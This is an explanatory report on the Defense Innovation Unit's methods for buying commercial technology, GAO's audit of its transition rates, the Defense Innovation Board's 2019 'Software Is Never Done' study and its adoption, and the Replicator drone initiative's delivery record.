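# Buying Commercial AI for the Pentagon: The Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Innovation Board

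## How does the Defense Innovation Unit buy commercial technology, and how often does it succeed?

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military. Its staff look for products that companies have already developed, arrange a trial with a military customer, and help that customer buy more if the trial works. Most of its projects involve drones, satellites, computer networks or software, including artificial intelligence. DIU has roughly $979 million for fiscal 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. (The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the secondary name Department of War.)

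The Defense Innovation Board (the Board) was a panel of outsiders who advised the Secretary of Defense but did not buy technology. The Pentagon created it in 2016 and merged it into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board in 2026. Its 2019 study, *Software Is Never Done*, argued for changing how the Pentagon buys and builds software.

DIU and the Board shared an approach that officials now call "commercial-first," which means looking for an existing commercial product before paying to develop a custom one. Section 3453 of Title 10, the part of the federal code that covers the armed forces, contains a similar preference. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Preference for Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, requires agency heads to define their needs "to the maximum extent practicable" so that commercial products can meet them. They must also research the market before writing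 new specifications. Congress made the preference stricter in December 2025. An agency may now buy a non-commercial product only after deciding that nothing suitable already exists. A senior acquisition official must confirm that decision in a signed memo, but the agency still has a good deal of discretion over what counts as "suitable."

### From outreach office to field activity

Secretary of Defense Ash Carter founded DIU in April 2015 as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, in Mountain View, California. The fullest public account of its record is *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. GAO found that the office at first mainly built contacts with technology companies. Carter relaunched it in May 2016, and it began running its own fast competitions for prototypes.

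By 2023 DIU's leaders had concluded that the prototypes showed what commercial technology could do but had only a limited effect on the military as a whole. In August, Doug Beck, a former Apple executive who had become director that April, announced a new phase called DIU 3.0. DIU would concentrate on the military's most urgent gaps and try to get products into full production. It put more staff inside the military's combatant commands and took a leading part in Replicator, the Pentagon's attempt to field drones in the thousands. Congress raised funding for DIU and two smaller bodies it absorbed from $87 million in fiscal 2022 to $185 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. About $589 million of the 2024 money was for fielding, and the Pentagon had not requested it.

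Beck resigned in August 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare to convert DIU into a "field activity", a more permanent status for offices that serve several military branches. His memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), made the change conditional on a certification to Congress. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced the new status on 14 January and named Owen West, a former Marine officer and Goldman Sachs partner, as its new director. He took over in March.

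West cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three. He listed them in an interview for DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026): drones and autonomous warfare; "kill webs", the satellites, sensors and networks that connect a target to a weapon; and "10x" technologies, which promise a large improvement in price, speed or capability. AI had been one of the seven. West described it as "a key horizontal, infused into all parts of the business", and DIU now has an "AI Crosscutter" lead alongside the three portfolio heads. Special AI projects continue, but a company selling AI presumably now has to fit its product into one of the three portfolios more often than before.

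West soon took temporary leave to run the Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems, as Vincent (2026) reported on 2 October in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*. His deputy Travis Metz, a former venture investor, became acting director. An unnamed official told Vincent that Metz reports directly to Hegseth, which matches a December 2023 law that moved DIU out from under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. But Hegseth's January memo also put DIU in a group of innovation offices led by Emil Michael, who holds that Under Secretary post and is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It is unclear how the two lines of authority would work in a disagreement.

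### The contract: Other Transaction agreements

DIU's main legal tool is the Other Transaction (OT) agreement, a binding agreement that is exempt from most federal procurement regulations. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, authorizes OTs for prototypes. An ordinary defense contract may require a company to set up accounting systems that only the government uses. Under an OT, the two sides can negotiate most of the terms. Companies generally keep the intellectual property they create and license some rights to the military, according to DIU's vendor guide, *Work With Us*.

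The exemption has conditions. A prototype project must meet at least one of four tests:

- a nontraditional contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants outside government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

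A nontraditional contractor is a company that has not recently done defense work subject to the government's full cost accounting rules. A large technology firm can therefore qualify, and a traditional arms manufacturer can take part if it brings in a suitable partner.

Some controls remain. Officials must use competition as far as practicable, and federal procurement ethics rules apply. Prototype deals above $100 million need a written justification, and those above $500 million also require 30 days' notice to Congress. Agreements worth more than $5 million normally give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, a right to examine the company's records. That right does not cover a company that had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year, so GAO often cannot examine the records of the newcomers DIU most wants to attract.

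For a company, the main value of a prototype project is the production contract that can follow. The military may award that contract without a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the company completed the project successfully. A trial worth a few million dollars can thus lead to an order many times larger.

### The Oracle protest

Oracle challenged one of these orders in 2018, and GAO's ruling in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) shows where the legal limit lay. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, wanted to shift old applications to a commercial cloud after some of its servers were damaged. DIU combined this need with those of two other defense offices and posted a one-paragraph problem statement in March 2017. Twenty-one companies answered, but Oracle did not. An Army contracting office signed a $2.4 million prototype agreement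 with REAN Cloud, a cloud services firm, to move up to six applications. In August the Army added the migration of whole "enclaves", or groups of connected systems, and raised the value to $9 million.

In February 2018 the Army gave REAN a production agreement with a ceiling of $950 million and opened it to orders from across the Pentagon. Two months earlier, Transportation Command had estimated the cost at about $117 million. Oracle protested the agreement. Senior Pentagon officials soon cut the ceiling to $65 million and limited the work to Transportation Command, but the protest went ahead.

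GAO does not usually hear protests about OT agreements, because they are not procurement contracts, but it will consider whether an agency had the authority to use one. In this case, it rejected Oracle's argument that moving software to a commercial cloud could not count as a prototype, but ruled against the Army on production for two reasons. First, the prototype agreement did not provide for follow-on production. The Army pointed to DIU's general solicitation, which had mentioned the possibility, but GAO held that a solicitation is not the agreement itself. Second, REAN had not finished the enclave work. The Army replied that REAN had finished the parts the Army wanted to buy, but GAO held that the law required completion of the whole project. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the agreement and start again in a way that complied with the law.

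GAO also noticed that the problem statement did not describe what Transportation Command wanted. DIU had asked for tools such as geospatial services, and for a government or on-premises cloud, but the command wanted neither geospatial services nor an on-premises system. Short, broad problem statements leave companies free to propose things the military has not thought of, but they can also leave a possible competitor unaware of what the military wants to buy.

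Congress has since loosened the rules. A 2022 amendment allows follow-on production even when the request for proposals never mentioned it, and a 2024 amendment allows production awards separate from the prototype agreement. Together they seem to remove most of GAO's first objection. But the law still uses some of its old wording. For production deals above $100 million, an official must make findings about the prototype agreement "that provided for" the production award, so a careful contracting officer would probably include a provision for follow-on production anyway. The completion requirement still applies, except that a consortium no longer has to finish all its projects before one of them can go into production.

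### The competition, step by step

DIU picks companies through a process called a Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO). In its 2025 audit, GAO followed several projects through this process, including an AI project called Harmonious Rook. For that project, the Air Force and other government partners wanted to know whether commercial data could reveal deliberate disruption of satellite positioning signals such as GPS.

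Before any solicitation, DIU staff question the military customer about the problem and check that a commercial market exists. This stage has no deadline. For Harmonious Rook, they found several firms that analyze geospatial data, many of which had never worked with the government. The military partner told GAO that without DIU it would have struggled to pick the right vendor because the industry was changing so much.

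DIU then posts a problem statement for about ten days. Companies usually respond with at most five pages of text or 15 slides. In the process GAO examined in the Oracle case, evaluators compared each brief with the stated problem and not with the other briefs, so several quite different ideas could go forward. DIU invites the promising companies to pitch, requests full proposals from the best of them, and negotiates. It aims to go from evaluating the briefs to signing an agreement in 60 to 90 days.

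Harmonious Rook produced four agreements, three of them for different prototypes to suit different customers. Splitting the work this way would have been harder in a conventional purchase, which begins with a fixed list of requirements. DIU could also vary its share of the cost, paying $2.1 million (almost 65 percent) toward one agreement and $0.6 million (almost 15 percent) toward another. The need was urgent and one partner had no funds ready, so DIU covered the shortfall.

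Prototype work should take 12 to 24 months. In November 2024, with the four Harmonious Rook agreements due to finish, officials told GAO that three of the prototypes were supplying data to support operations in several organizations. GAO reported no production award for the project.

The Pentagon calls the move from a finished prototype to a production contract "transition". Transition has no time target, and it can be slow even when the product works.

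### What GAO's audit found

GAO conducted the audit between May 2023 and February 2025. Its auditors analyzed DIU's own data on every prototype agreement from fiscal 2016 through 2023 and judged the data reliable enough for the audit. They also studied six projects in more depth, one from each of DIU's technology portfolios at the time. They favored expensive projects and spoke to end users on only three, so the findings from these six cannot be generalized to DIU's other projects.

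DIU made 450 prototype awards in those years, and the government legally committed about $1.7 billion to them. More than 90 percent of that money came from the military services and other partners, so for most of this period DIU largely ran competitions with other organizations' budgets. One advantage was that a partner that pays for a trial has at least some interest in the result.

DIU reported that 62 agreements had led to production awards, with a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion. A ceiling is the most the military may order, and it can be far above what anyone expects to spend, as it was in the REAN deal.

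DIU took longer to make awards than it intended. GAO measured the time from receipt of a company's proposal to the award and found that 85 percent of awards missed the 90-day target, "averaging about 172 days". Neither this wording nor GAO's description of its method makes clear whether 172 days is the average for all awards or only for the late ones. If it covers only the late ones, the average for all awards was between about 146 and 160 days. If it covers all awards, the late ones averaged at least 186 days. Either way, DIU typically needed around five or six months. Officials told GAO that they were keeping the target as an ideal and did not expect to reach it soon.

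The six projects ended in quite different ways:

| Project | Obligated through fiscal 2023 | Result GAO reported in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious Rook (detecting GPS disruption) | $8.3 million | Three of four prototypes supplying data to operators |
| Hybrid Space Architecture (linking government and commercial networks) | $26.0 million | Nine agreements, chosen from 132 proposals, due to finish by September 2024 |
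| Small underwater drone | $16.9 million | Two prototypes finished in 2019; one reached a Navy production contract in 2023 |
| Cyber Threat Telemetry (commercial data on hackers) | $3.4 million | Three of four prototypes in production with US Cyber Command |
| Real-Time Information and Effects (open-source data for targeting) | $51.3 million | Production agreement awarded |
| Blended Wing Body (fuel-efficient aircraft) | $52.2 million | One of two efforts moved to an Air Force contract for more prototyping |

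### Two success rates

DIU usually measures its success by its transition rate, which is 51 percent. Using a different denominator gives about 14 percent (62 out of 450), and both figures are correct.

The 51 percent is a share of projects with at least one completed prototype. (GAO's one-page summary calls it a share of "completed prototypes", which is looser than the definition in the body of the audit.) The 14 percent is a share of all agreements, including those still under way in 2023. One project can contain many agreements. Cyber Threat Telemetry had four, and three went into production, so it counts as one success by project and three out of four by agreement. It would still have counted as one successful project if only one agreement had gone into production.

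The lower number therefore understates DIU's success. Many of the 450 agreements had not had time to finish, and DIU often funds rival prototypes knowing that the customer may want only one. The higher number overstates a company's chances because it leaves out projects that never finished a prototype and ignores the companies that lost within successful projects. DIU officials told GAO that a rate of roughly half was a reasonable level of risk. They pointed out that a prototype can work and still not be adopted because the program office cannot find long-term funding.

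Neither number is evidence of military effect. A production contract may be small, deliveries may come late, and troops may not use what they receive. The counts can also miss real use. According to the officials, Harmonious Rook was helping operators without a reported production award. Judging DIU's effect would require knowing how much equipment reached units and what it changed, preferably compared with what the same customers could have bought through ordinary contracts. GAO did not attempt that comparison. In his May testimony to a House subcommittee, *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* (2026), West called technology in the hands of troops "the only measure of transition that matters". The published transition rate does not show how often DIU meets that standard.

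GAO's main criticism was that DIU had no good way of measuring how often it succeeded. Before 2023 DIU had five performance goals, and only the two about speed had both a number and a deadline. For transitions, it set target percentages in some years but not others. DIU had planned to have measurable goals for DIU 3.0 by February 2024, but it still had none that September, and officials said they were concentrating on carrying out the strategy and spending the budget. This was a bad time to lack such goals, because Congress had just increased that budget fivefold.

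The audit made six recommendations. Three were about setting measurable goals, collecting the data and using it, and the others concerned the two absorbed bodies and DIU's coordination with other innovation offices. DIU agreed with all six. In May 2025 it told GAO that a working group would set numerical targets in time for its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO still lists all six as open and has posted no later update from DIU. In his July 2026 interview with DefenseScoop, West promised public "scorecards" covering fielded equipment and cost savings as well as contracting speed.

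### After the award

A company that wins a contract quickly can still face delays afterward. West told the House subcommittee that rapid contracting "alone is insufficient", and described companies held up over classified facilities, testing and cybersecurity approval. Software generally needs an Authority to Operate, a formal security approval, before it can run on a military network. A company also needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified work, and a young firm may have nowhere suitable to do that work. Without a clearance, it may not be able to learn the full details of what the military needs.

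DIU launched its Bridge Program in August 2026 to deal with these problems. West set three goals for the first year in a memo reported in DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster*: open shared classified facilities around the country, halve the time for cyber authorizations, and give young companies better access to testing. DIU had already contracted for commercially run sites in nine states. Its test team plans to run technical tests and trials with troops at the same time, rather than one after the other, as is usual.

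Under its more unusual plan for clearances, DIU would sponsor companies in a chosen field of technology for a facility clearance and hold it for them, probably for more than a year. In return, the companies would give DIU information about their products, such as a product roadmap, under a low-cost prototype contract. Sarah Pearson, who leads the program, described the plan to Vincent in September (*DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, 2026). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would still decide who qualifies. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said that a new procedure had already made clearances for such companies five to six times faster by checking people, premises and paperwork at the same time.

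For now, only companies already in DIU's portfolio can use these services, according to DIU's *Bridge Program*, though DIU says it is working with other Pentagon offices to extend them. Under a separate program that Congress created in December 2025, managers of existing weapons and software programs can ask DIU to find a commercial product and help integrate it into those programs. The Pentagon must report the results to Congress within two years, and the program expires at the end of 2030.

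## What did "Software Is Never Done" recommend, and what came of it?

The Board's 2019 study was about changing the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules, which DIU works around one project at a time. Congress ordered the study in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, telling the Board to review how the Pentagon buys and develops software and to recommend specific changes, including new laws. *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) followed 18 months of talks with program offices, contractors, programmers and congressional staff.

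J. Michael McQuade, a former United Technologies executive, and Richard Murray, an engineering professor at Caltech, led the work. The other members were Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who had run the CIA-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel; Milo Medin, a Google vice president; Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of the civic technology group Code for America; and Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril.

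McQuade and colleagues admitted that most of their advice was old. A 1987 panel under the computer scientist Fred Brooks had said much the same, and they counted 37 years of similar reports that had little effect. They partly blamed a "frozen middle" of officials who had succeeded under the existing rules and saw mainly risk in new ones. Congress felt it had already granted flexible powers, such as OTs, that the Pentagon was not fully using. The rules had developed around buying ships and aircraft that take decades to deliver. "Software Is Never Done" therefore proposed a separate system for software, because another set of exceptions would still leave officials working against the default rules.

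### Speed, people and a different kind of product

"Software Is Never Done" used speed as its main measure of a software program. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials spend years writing requirements, a contractor builds everything on the list, and testers check the result at the end. By then the users may need something else. The study favored "DevSecOps", in which a team releases a basic version early, learns from its users and improves it in short cycles, with security checks in each one. It called for a first version within six months and improvements every three months.

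McQuade and colleagues also argued that delivering software faster makes it safer. This is convincing for security patches, since a military that takes 18 months to close a known hole gives attackers that long to use it. It is less convincing for new features, which can introduce faults. The Board's proposed metrics partly address this by limiting the share of updates that fail.

The second theme was digital talent. The study repeats Steve Jobs's claim that the best programmer can be 50 or 100 times better than an average one, which was an opinion he gave in an interview, not a measurement. A better argument in the study is that officials who do not understand software cannot tell when a contractor is going wrong. The Pentagon would therefore need skilled programmers even if it bought all its software from companies.

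The study's title comes from its third theme, that software differs from hardware. A shipyard can finish a ship and hand it over for maintenance, but programmers keep changing software for as long as people use it. McQuade and colleagues added that different kinds of software, such as an email system and an engine controller, need different rules.

### Four types of software

The study sorts software by how much of it is specific to the military and how closely it depends on special hardware. The Defense Innovation Board's *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019) and the papers published with it give targets for each type:

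| Type | Advice | First useful version | Automated test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: off-the-shelf product | Buy it unmodified and change the office's procedures to fit | Under 1 month | Not applicable |
| B: commercial product adapted for the military | Buy it, then configure it and keep adjusting it | Under 3 months | Over 90% |
| C: custom code on ordinary computers | Write it with commercial methods and open-source tools | Under 6 months | Over 90% |
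| D: custom code on custom hardware | Write it, with extensive analysis and testing before use | Under 1 year | 100% |

Suppose the Pentagon wants an office assistant that drafts emails and summarizes documents. This work is much the same in any large organization, so the assistant would count as an off-the-shelf product. Officials would license it unchanged and have people using it within a month. They would choose a vendor partly by how quickly it releases updates and would not ask for the source code. If they then connected the assistant to military records and wrote their own scripts for it, it would become an adapted product. They would need automated tests, access to the military-specific code, and a local team able to extend the assistant.

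Missile software that picks out a target from sensor data would be at the other end of the scale. It has to react within a fixed time on the missile's own processor, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. A contractor or a military team would write it, and the government would receive all the source code. Engineers would test it in simulation and on an "iron bird", a ground rig that reproduces the real hardware. Fewer than 1 percent of updates should need reversing.

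The Board still wanted a basic version of such software within a year, rather than the three to five years it considered typical for the Pentagon. It also wanted newly found security holes fixed within a week. Urgent fixes would have to go out before a full security audit was complete, since the Board allowed up to three months for one. The Board called its targets "notional", and they are more useful for comparing types of software than for judging a particular program.

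The scheme sets testing targets by the type of code and hardware, which is a weakness for AI. A program that suggests targets to planners in an operations center may run on ordinary computers, which would put it in type C with a lower testing target than the missile's software, even though its mistakes could be just as deadly. The study also classifies software by use, separating weapons from planning systems, but it doesn't base the testing targets on that classification.

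### Buying and building

McQuade and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon "should not build something that it can buy". If a commercial product does 80 percent of the job, they recommended that officials buy it and adjust either the product or their requirements. This is close to what officials now mean by commercial-first. The study applied this advice most strongly to accounting, personnel and other office systems, but also recommended commercial products for logistics and mission planning wherever possible.

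But this advice appears in a section on problems that the members "could not figure out how to fix". They said the Pentagon spread small sums across many technology companies and rarely gave one a contract large enough to build a business on. They also conceded that there would often be no obvious product to buy. For those cases they wanted the military to have its own programmers, shared tools and the right to change its own code. The study therefore supports buying commercial software first where a product fits, and recommends that the Pentagon become much better at building software where none does.

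### What the Pentagon had adopted by 2023

The study made ten main recommendations under four "lines of effort": rewriting the rules, sharing infrastructure, developing talent, and changing how the Pentagon and its contractors work. It left 16 more for later. GAO's *Software Acquisition* (2023) rated four of the main ten as fully or substantially in place and six as partly in place.

| Recommendation | GAO's rating | Position by early 2023 |
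|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | | |
| New acquisition pathway for software | Full or substantial | Open to programs, but voluntary |
| Single budget category | Full or substantial | Pilot with eight programs |
| **Infrastructure** | | |
| Shared digital infrastructure | Partial | 29 "software factories"; cloud systems still separate |
| Automated testing | Partial | Rules mainly for pathway programs |
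| Mutual acceptance of security approvals | Partial | Some guidance issued, some still missing |
| **Talent** | | |
| Software development units in each service | Partial | Teams in place, but no separate career track |
| Training for leaders and program managers | Full or substantial | New courses available |
| **Practice** | | |
| Access to source code | Partial | Rules mainly for pathway programs |
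| Security as a first-order concern | Full or substantial | Policy in place; results depended on programs |
| Flexible feature lists instead of rigid requirements | Partial | Rules mainly for pathway programs |

The Pentagon had not completely dropped any of the ten recommendations. But officials told GAO that they did not have to follow an advisory board's advice and preferred to encourage modern methods rather than require them.

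Congress required a separate route for acquiring software in 2019, and the Pentagon issued rules for the Software Acquisition Pathway in October 2020. A program on the pathway skips the military's usual joint process for approving requirements. After a planning phase, a small team of users, developers, testers and security specialists builds the software in repeated releases and tracks its speed and quality. The policy calls for new capabilities at least once a year, which is slower than the three-month cycle in "Software Is Never Done".

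GAO counted 49 programs on the pathway in March 2023. The number has probably grown since, because the Pentagon later ordered wider use of the pathway. Nearly all the most expensive weapon programs were on other pathways in 2022, although many were writing large amounts of software. In a separate audit, GAO found that weapon programs outside the pathway had no equivalent guidance for overseeing software that arrives in repeated releases.

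Programs can also claim to use fast development methods without delivering software quickly. In 2021, 36 weapon programs told GAO that they used Agile, a general term for developing software in short cycles, but only six said they delivered software to users in less than three months. The Board had anticipated this problem in a guide called *Detecting Agile BS*.

"Software Is Never Done" recommended a single budget category for all software work. Congress normally gives the Pentagon separate money for research and development, procurement, and operations and maintenance, categories that officials call "colors of money". A programmer who fixes a fault and adds a feature on the same afternoon may be doing work that belongs in two categories, and a program can run short in one category while it still has money in another.

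In December 2020 Congress let a pilot group, initially eight programs, spend research money on all three kinds of work. By May 2022 it had not approved the Pentagon's recent requests to add more, and at the end of that year lawmakers encouraged the Pentagon to stop asking until it could collect data on whether performance had improved. GAO's rating of "substantial" seems generous for an experiment with eight programs, since "Software Is Never Done" had recommended a permanent category. Congress also had reason to be cautious, because separate categories help it see what its money buys. The study warned that reforms would be hard to sell unless they gave Congress another way to see this.

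McQuade and colleagues recommended shared infrastructure for writing and testing code. Each program built its own, which they compared to a customer paying for a whole factory every time it needs a car. By August 2022 the military had 29 software factories, including the Air Force's Kessel Run and the Army's Software Factory. They supply common tools and teams that use them. But in its 2022 strategy the Pentagon still aimed to join up "disparate cloud efforts", so some of the duplication had probably moved from individual programs to the factories.

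The study also recommended that offices accept each other's security approvals, known as Authorities to Operate. Progress has been slow, and faster approvals are still a goal of DIU's Bridge Program seven years later.

**In-house teams.** The military lets doctors and lawyers spend their careers in their profession, but it often rotates programmers into unrelated jobs. "Software Is Never Done" recommended that each service create units of military and civilian programmers, with their own career track and promotion based on skill. The software factories supplied many of these teams, but GAO found that they lacked the separate career track and commercial-style recruitment, the parts of the plan meant to keep good people.

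**Source code.** Without the source code, the military may be unable to inspect a program, fix it or move it to a new computer unless the original contractor agrees. "Software Is Never Done" recommended access to all code written specifically for the military, along with the tools needed to rebuild the program. Companies could still protect products they had developed with their own money. Programs on the pathway must now plan for the delivery of source code and data. For other non-commercial software, a federal law requires the Pentagon only to consider asking for the code, as far as practicable. Source code would also be less useful for an AI model than for ordinary software. The study noted that in machine learning "data becomes more important than code", but its recommendation doesn't cover training data.

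### The orders of 2025 and after

In March 2025 Hegseth directed the Pentagon's components to use the pathway (Albon, 2025, *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*). Previously they had only been encouraged to use it. Many specialists saw the memo as a first step and wanted changes to funding, testing and the workforce to follow (Albon, 2025, *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change*). These were largely the changes that "Software Is Never Done" had recommended and that the Pentagon had only partly made.

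In Executive Order 14265, signed on 9 April 2025, President Trump told the Pentagon to prefer commercial solutions and OTs, plan reforms of its buying process and acquisition workforce, and remove unnecessary internal rules. The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy followed in November. West told Congress that the pathway was a key part of this strategy and that CSOs and OTs, the competitions and contracts that DIU pioneered, were now the default way to buy software. *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll gave them priority in the Army's software buying.

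These orders most directly support the half of the study about buying. An official can sign an OT without deciding which type of appropriation will pay for updates five years later, or who in the government will be able to evaluate the code.

The Pentagon gave some attention to the half about building software in September 2026, when its guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect. The guidance sets procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI lets small military teams write reliable software quickly, custom code will become cheaper, though someone will still have to check and maintain it. The Pentagon would then have less reason to accept a commercial product that meets only 80 percent of its needs.

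The most recent evidence on weapons is mixed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that weapon programs had increased their use of modern software approaches outside the pathway, so a count of pathway programs understates how far the methods have spread. But few programs had built or started a "minimum viable product", the basic early version that the study recommended as the starting point for every software program. GAO was looking at whole weapons as well as their software. Most programs also reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing the staff they had lost, which is a bad sign for a reform that depends on officials who understand software. The assessment covers only expensive weapons, and it came within a year of the November strategy, which is too early to judge the 2025 orders.

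### Conflicts of interest and the end of the Board

Critics objected that Board members with money in technology companies were advising the Pentagon to buy more from such companies. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the Board when it published the study and was still a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stephens had a more direct interest, because Anduril sells to the military. "Software Is Never Done" names Palantir and SpaceX as the only venture-backed defense businesses since the Cold War to reach valuations of several billion dollars, and uses them to argue for larger bets on new companies. Founders Fund had invested in both, which the passage does not mention.

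Outside advisers of this kind usually serve as "special government employees". A criminal law bars them from taking part in a specific matter, such as a contract award, that would directly affect their finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The law generally does not cover broad policy. A member with shares in a cloud company would have to stay out of a decision on that company's contract, but could normally help write advice in favor of commercial software. Members' financial disclosures are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the rules are working.

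Defenders of such boards reply that the Pentagon needs advice from people who have built software businesses, and that most of these people have investments. The Board also had no power to award contracts or make officials follow its advice. Some of its proposals, such as hiring more government programmers, could even reduce contractors' sales. But its demand for source code applied to custom military software and not to unmodified commercial products, so it would have burdened traditional contractors more than companies like Google. None of this shows that the members acted improperly, and earlier panels had reached many of the same conclusions. Still, the advice to make larger bets on new companies needs evidence beyond the Board's own authority.

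The Board returned to the subject in January 2025, advising in *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* that DIU needed more money and infrastructure. The study appears in the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Defense Innovation Board Products*. DIU's budget for fiscal 2026 is about the same as in 2024, though the Bridge Program should meet part of the need for infrastructure.

Until the 2026 merger, the Board reported to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense. The new board's website is part of chief technology officer Emil Michael's, so the board's advice may now go mainly to him.

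## Did Replicator show that DIU could deliver at scale?

Replicator was DIU's first attempt to help get thousands of units of a technology to troops. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced on 28 August 2023 that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. An attritable system is a drone or other uncrewed vehicle cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. Hicks wanted large numbers of them to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops.

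Hicks also wanted a process that the Pentagon could repeat for other urgent needs. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Replicator worked. Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and chose Replicator's name. The two are defending their own project, and after they left the Pentagon in January 2025 they could follow it only through public information.

### Who chose the drones and who bought them

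Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the main decisions through a quarterly steering group. Regional commanders, especially those in the Pacific, explained what they needed, and the military services nominated systems. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, about three months after the group's first meeting. These steps normally take a year or two, but officials saved time by doing them in parallel, for example by confirming a requirement on one secure call instead of passing a memo between offices.

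Replicator only partly tested whether DIU could deliver at scale, because DIU's main role was coordination. Hicks called it the "engine room." Its director chaired a monthly working group, and its staff resolved whatever was holding up a system. DIU also ran some of the competitions, including those for uncrewed boats and software. But the services did most of the buying, according to T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU and spoke on the panel transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, told the same audience that this was deliberate, because DIU could not have changed the services' habits by doing the work for them.

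Hicks announced the target before anyone had chosen a system. She had told few people in advance because she had seen officials water down earlier reforms. A small team had checked that enough suitable systems were in production or close to it, but the target still influenced what people worked on. Kumar recalled that after the speech "we all went to hardware", and that software turned out to be the harder problem.

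### A billion dollars and two broken budgets

Replicator's first phase was to cost about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon had already sent Congress its request for fiscal 2024, so officials planned to use money in existing programs and reprogram the rest, which means moving funds from one approved purpose to another. Larger moves need Congress's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a $300 million reprogramming request from fiscal 2023 funds, $200 million in 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for 2025.

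These amounts add up to $1 billion, but they may partly overlap. Hicks and Sherman write that Senate appropriators canceled the funding the Pentagon had offered to give up and put the money into the 2024 budget, rather than wait for the reprogramming request to go through all four committees. They also write that the public figure for that year was lower than the real one because exact budget lines would have revealed what the Pentagon was buying.

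Congress passed the 2024 budget almost six months late. It never passed a regular defense budget for 2025 and mostly extended the previous year's funding. A July 2025 law included $500 million that seems to have filled the gap, but it came only weeks before the deadline, almost certainly too late to put many more drones in the field on time.

Budget problems explain only part of what followed. Kumar said Replicator's leaders had not seen money as the main constraint, and DIU had some funds it could spend on either research or production. The first systems also reached troops in the late spring of 2024, soon after the budget passed.

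### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon has confirmed only some of the systems. One is AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a "loitering munition" that can circle an area until it has a target and then dive into it. Others are Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. Replicator reportedly also includes Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle.

By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 firms and given contracts to over 30. Three-quarters of the winners were nontraditional contractors, and many were getting their first Pentagon contract. This was a success for DIU.

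The second batch of purchases focused more on software. The Pentagon chose seven companies to work on autonomy and on command and control, so that drones from different makers could share information and divide up a task even when an enemy was jamming their signals. Kumar said the problem becomes much harder above about 30 machines. Allen's team also had to spend about six months collecting data from across the Pentagon before developers could make good use of it.

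Much of the hardware was commercial only in a loose sense, since civilians do not buy loitering munitions. AeroVironment had already developed the Switchblade, so the Pentagon did not need to start a new design, but Kumar recalled that production was still "in the single digits" when Replicator began. The commercial market for small drones belongs largely to DJI, a Chinese company, and the US military cannot legally buy Chinese drone components. DIU therefore had much less to choose from than it would in cloud computing, where American companies already have a huge civilian business. Replicator was "commercial" mostly in the kind of company it bought from and the style of contract it used, and the Pentagon often had to help create the supply it wanted to buy.

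Secrecy made this harder. Young companies need to show private investors that they are winning orders, but the Pentagon would not name a supplier until it had reviewed the company's cyber defenses and decided what was classified. DIU had never had the authority to classify information, so another office had to issue the rules. Hicks and Sherman admit they should have anticipated this.

### Hundreds by the deadline

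At the Brookings event on 21 August 2025, Allen said that his team had delivered "hundreds" of drones by the time he left that summer, with "thousands more on contract". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports similar accounts from several current and former officials, but the Pentagon would not provide a number. "Hundreds" means at most 999, which is less than half of 2,000, about the lowest number that "multiple thousands" could mean. Deliveries may have sped up after Allen left, but if the total had passed 2,000 by the end of August, officials would probably have said so, even while keeping the details secret.

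Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track to meet its deadline when they left. They "cannot say for sure" what happened afterward, but add that it may have reached the goal since. They quote Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, who said in December 2025 that the effort was "very much alive". His support suggests that commanders find the systems useful, but it doesn't show how many were delivered.

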